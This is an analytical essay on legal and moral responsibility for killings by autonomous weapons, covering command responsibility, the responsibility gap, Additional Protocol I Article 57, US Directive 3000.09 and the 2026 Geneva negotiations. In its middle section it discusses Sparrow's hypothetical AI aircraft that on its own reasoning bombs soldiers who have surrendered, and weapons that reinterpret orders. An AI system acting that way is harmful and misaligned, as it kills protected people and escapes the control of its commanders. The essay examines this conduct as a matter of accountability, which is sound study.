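People become less reliable in battle for reasons that do not affect machines. Hepworth and colleagues list injury, impaired senses and depleted mental resources among the things that change behaviour in war. A soldier who lost a friend in the morning may want revenge by the afternoon. A colonel has to allow for such effects when trusting a captain who has been awake for two days, but not when relying on a munition's software.

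The benefit of using a machine is greatest where fear makes people shoot too early. A soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a speeding car because waiting another second could be fatal. A machine could wait for the car to stop or hit the barrier, since the army would lose only equipment. But somebody has to program it to wait, and an army with troops behind the barrier might set it to fire as early as a frightened soldier would.

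Machines can also behave worse over time without being tired or angry, as the models in Drinkall's simulations did. They lack pity as well as hatred, so a company of machines given the order that Sibille refused would have carried it out unless somebody had built in a refusal beforehand.

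## Who answers for a killing when the decision was delegated

The court in Darmstadt could convict Nöll and Zimber for the killings at Krucha because both men had chosen to carry out Commichau's order. If Commichau had sent machines, he would have been just as guilty, since a commander who intends a massacre commits the crime whatever means he uses. But the court would have had no subordinates to try. Legal responsibility is harder to assign when the commander intended nothing unlawful and the wrong people died anyway.

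### What a commander cannot hand over

Armies teach officers that they can delegate authority but not responsibility, but Hepworth and colleagues write that mission command "delegates responsibility". These statements can both be true because "responsibility" has two meanings. If a colonel orders a captain to hold a bridge, holding it becomes the captain's job, but the colonel still has to answer to the general for what happens there. The maxim is only about this second kind of responsibility, which the colonel can't escape by blaming the captain.

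Responsibility of this kind does not require personal fault. Navies often relieve a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep. A criminal conviction is different because a court has to find the accused personally guilty.

The maxim fits machines up to a point, because a colonel who launches munitions still has to answer for where they strike. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the same point in the draft then under discussion in its *Statement on Box V*, delivered to the group in March 2026. However, the colonel answers alone for a munition, whereas a captain acting on delegated authority would also have to answer for the result.

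### Command responsibility

Criminal law sometimes holds commanders liable for killings they did not order. General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission tried Yamashita in late 1945 for failing in his duty to control the troops. His lawyers replied that American attacks had wrecked his communications. They also said that he had ordered his forces out of Manila, but that naval troops he barely controlled had stayed to fight. The commission sentenced him to death.

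The US Supreme Court reviewed the commission's authority and the charge, but not the evidence. In February 1946 it held that a commander must take the measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now condemning him for losing it. The US Army hanged Yamashita that month. Murphy's objection applies directly to mission command, because an army could hardly practise it if every commander whose radio failed became criminally liable for his troops' crimes.

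Later law set more conditions for holding a commander responsible. The best-known version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court but accept command responsibility in some form. The table applies the article's conditions for military commanders to a soldier who shoots prisoners and to a munition that hits a civilian vehicle.

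| What a prosecutor must prove | Soldier | Munition |
|---|---|---|
| Forces under the commander committed a crime | The soldier meant to kill prisoners | A munition has no intent, and the court tries only human beings |
| The commander had effective control of those forces | Orders, discipline and the power to punish | Complete control before launch, none once jammed |
| The commander knew, or should have known, of the crimes | Reports, or earlier abuses by the same unit | Test results and past failures, which give warning of errors, not crimes |
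| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them | The commander could have stopped the soldier or called in investigators | The commander could have withdrawn the weapon, but had nobody to punish |
| The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly | Better discipline would have prevented the shooting | Better limits might have prevented the strike |

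Article 28 holds a commander responsible for crimes committed by others. The prosecutor must prove every condition, and the case against the munition's commander fails at the first because nobody else has committed a crime.

Distance can also protect a commander of human troops. In 2018 the court's appeals judges voted three to two to acquit Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose soldiers had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country from a distance. The acquittal still left the soldiers who committed the murders liable to prosecution. Mission command depends on that personal liability. The colonel can let the captain out of sight partly because the captain will have to answer personally for any crime.

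A legislature could make a weapon a legal person, as it has done with companies. But a fine hurts a company because its owners lose money, and a weapon owns nothing. Deleting or retraining the weapon's software would prevent a repetition, but that is a repair rather than a punishment. Legal personhood might also do harm by letting the people who built and launched the weapon shift the blame to it.

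### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it acts on, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict or influence what it does, and nobody can justly blame them for the result. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

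Sparrow, the philosopher who doubts that a computer could explain a death to a grieving relative, applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft flown by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if somebody can justly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
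2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine's choices no longer follow from what they wrote.
3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the machine made and the orders did not settle.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use the machine.

Premise 1 is too strong if it requires someone to blame for every wrongful death, because killings by human soldiers would not always meet that requirement either. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, on the grounds that those who directed and carried out the attack had not known it was a hospital. It is harder to dismiss the narrower premise that an army should not organize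 its killing so that no one is criminally responsible for acts that would be murder if a soldier committed them.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. Matthias's reason for it does not apply to most present weapons, since an army can freeze a weapon's software before launch. Frozen software can still behave unexpectedly in situations nobody tested, but its users can at least know that this happens and decide whether to take the risk.

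### What the replies concede

The most common reply is that the commander is liable for choosing the weapon, as with any other weapon. An officer who shells a town is responsible for where the shells land, even though nobody can steer them in flight. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it fair only as long as the machine's errors resemble the scatter of artillery. If the machine really chooses its targets, he argued, the commander would be blamed for a choice the commander did not make. Anyone who gives this reply has therefore stopped treating the machine as a subordinate, because a colonel is not responsible for a captain's murders in the same way that he is responsible for his artillery.

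The reply also does not cover some killings. Devitt notes that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Criminal courts often require prosecutors to prove more than that the outcome was foreseeable. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was only reckless in using a weapon may escape conviction under it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo.

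Governments tend to answer instead that an unbroken chain of human decisions leads to every strike. At the UN talks in Geneva, Israel's delegate said people may exercise judgment when designing the system, setting its limits, planning the mission and activating the weapon. Britain's delegate warned against fixing responsibility too narrowly at a single point. Both statements appear in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh's delegate feared that such wording could let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

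The chain exists, but everyone in it may have done their own part reasonably well, and a criminal court cannot combine their small shares of blame to make one person guilty. Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct the chain. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts that find, confirm and attack a target can change with circumstances. If people made every decision that matters before launch, the machine had none of the captain's discretion, which the comparison with mission command was supposed to justify giving it.

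Others accept that present law leaves a gap because it has no place for a machine subordinate, and they want to change the law. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons, whether or not any individual was at fault. Families would not have to prove what a colonel or a programmer had known. The proposal treats these weapons much as civil law treats explosives or dangerous animals, whose keepers pay for the damage. Legislators could also rewrite command responsibility so that a commander is guilty of supervising a machine badly even though the machine committed no crime.

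The artillery comparison is probably good enough for a fixed-rule weapon, since the weapon's behaviour follows from limits that a person set. The comparison becomes less convincing as machines get better at reinterpreting orders. A weapon with as much freedom as a captain would suit mission command best, but it would also make it hardest to find anyone guilty of a killing.

### Article 57 and a strike that nobody foresaw

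Lawyers who favour existing law usually begin with the duties that apply before an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians and places particular duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it
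- refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage
- pick the target that endangers civilians least, if several would give a similar advantage

They must also warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts similar duties.

For an autonomous weapon, the people who plan or decide on an attack are those who set the weapon's limits and activate it. They have to verify a type of target in a certain place, because the weapon will choose the individual object later. According to the Geneva transcript, Britain and Singapore stressed that commanders are judged in law on the effects they could expect, and that the law does not require perfect prediction. The ICRC's delegate told the same meeting that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances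 of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

Article 57 adds that an attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, but does not specify to whom. When a munition is jammed, people may not find out until after the attack, so preventing the mistake depends entirely on the precautions taken before launch.

Even good precautions can fail. Suppose a colonel wants to keep enemy tanks off a desert road. Drones have watched the road for two days and seen only military traffic, the nearest village is empty, and aid agencies have reported no movements. The colonel launches six munitions that will attack tracked armoured vehicles along four kilometres of the road for 40 minutes. In tests against buses, tractors and armoured ambulances, the munitions made no errors. On these facts, activating them is lawful.

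Jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. Because a flood has closed their usual route, a mine-clearing charity's crew turns on to the road in a machine built on an old tank hull. The machine is white, with the charity's name along its side in letters a metre high. The munitions measure only shape and heat, and both match the target's. One munition hits the machine and kills three civilians.

A sergeant who read those letters and still fired an anti-tank missile would have committed a war crime. The colonel would not be criminally responsible, provided the colonel had trained the sergeant properly, had no warning and handed the case to prosecutors. When the munition struck, nobody had read the letters. The colonel took the precautions that Article 57 requires and did not intend to hit civilians, and Article 28 does not apply because no subordinate committed a crime. The engineers and testers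 were careful too. Some lawyers would deny that the strike broke the law, since the law normally excuses an attacker's honest and reasonable mistake. The general can still relieve the colonel, and the state can pay the families, but no prosecutor has a promising case.

The difference from the sergeant is limited to strikes that a person on the spot would have known to be wrong. Through a thermal sight at night, the sergeant might also have seen only a hot shape with tracks, and would then be no more guilty than the colonel. The difference also narrows with experience. Once the army has learned about the white machine, a colonel who launches the same munitions over another road that mine-clearers use can no longer call the result unforeseeable. But the army will learn this only if investigators can find out why the munition struck, which requires records that survive the explosion.

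### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy deals with most of this before anyone launches the weapon. Directive 3000.09, whose latest public version dates from 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's primer, officials want a standard that can vary by weapon and situation. Human judgment here means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each strike.

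The rest of the directive makes the phrase somewhat more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. Some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those protecting ships from sudden mass attacks, are exempt from this review.

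The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. This puts a duty on human beings at each stage, as the maxim would suggest, but it does not make any of them guilty of an unforeseen strike. The colonel on the desert road could comply with the whole directive and the strike could still kill the three civilians.

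### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The 18 December draft of their expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates spent much of their time discussing the order of those words.

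Israel and Britain preferred "control and human judgement" to the earlier wording, "human judgment and control". The Israeli delegate argued that the earlier wording, presented as a single idea, leads people to read it as continuous human control over the weapon. Supporters of the earlier wording feared that the change would let control pass to something other than a human, and Human Rights Watch asked delegates to link "human" to both words. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, reports that Pakistan had offered definitions a year earlier. Judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and control meant being able to act on that decision, such as by stopping an attack under way. By those definitions, the colonel on the desert road exercised judgement but lost much of the control when the link failed.

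The group's chair, presenting the final report, described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, according to the United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States agreed on this wording but not on what it requires. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch interprets the report as affirming that compliance requires human control and judgement. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

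Several deletions matter more for the question of who answers. Hankyoreh 21's comparison of the June draft with the final report found that delegates had removed:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what a weapon does
- a ban on using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires
- a rule against a weapon substantially changing its targets or mission limits without human action or approval

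Investigators would need traceability to learn from the white machine. The ban on unpredictable effects would have strengthened the case against a careless commander, although the American delegate called it redundant because the text already required lawful use. The rule on changing targets would have forbidden much of the reinterpretation expected of subordinates under mission command, so a state that wants machines to act on intent had good reason to oppose it. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by artificial intelligence.

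On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions and that Russia argued existing law already covers these weapons. One campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a single objection could block it under the consensus rule. A binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it.
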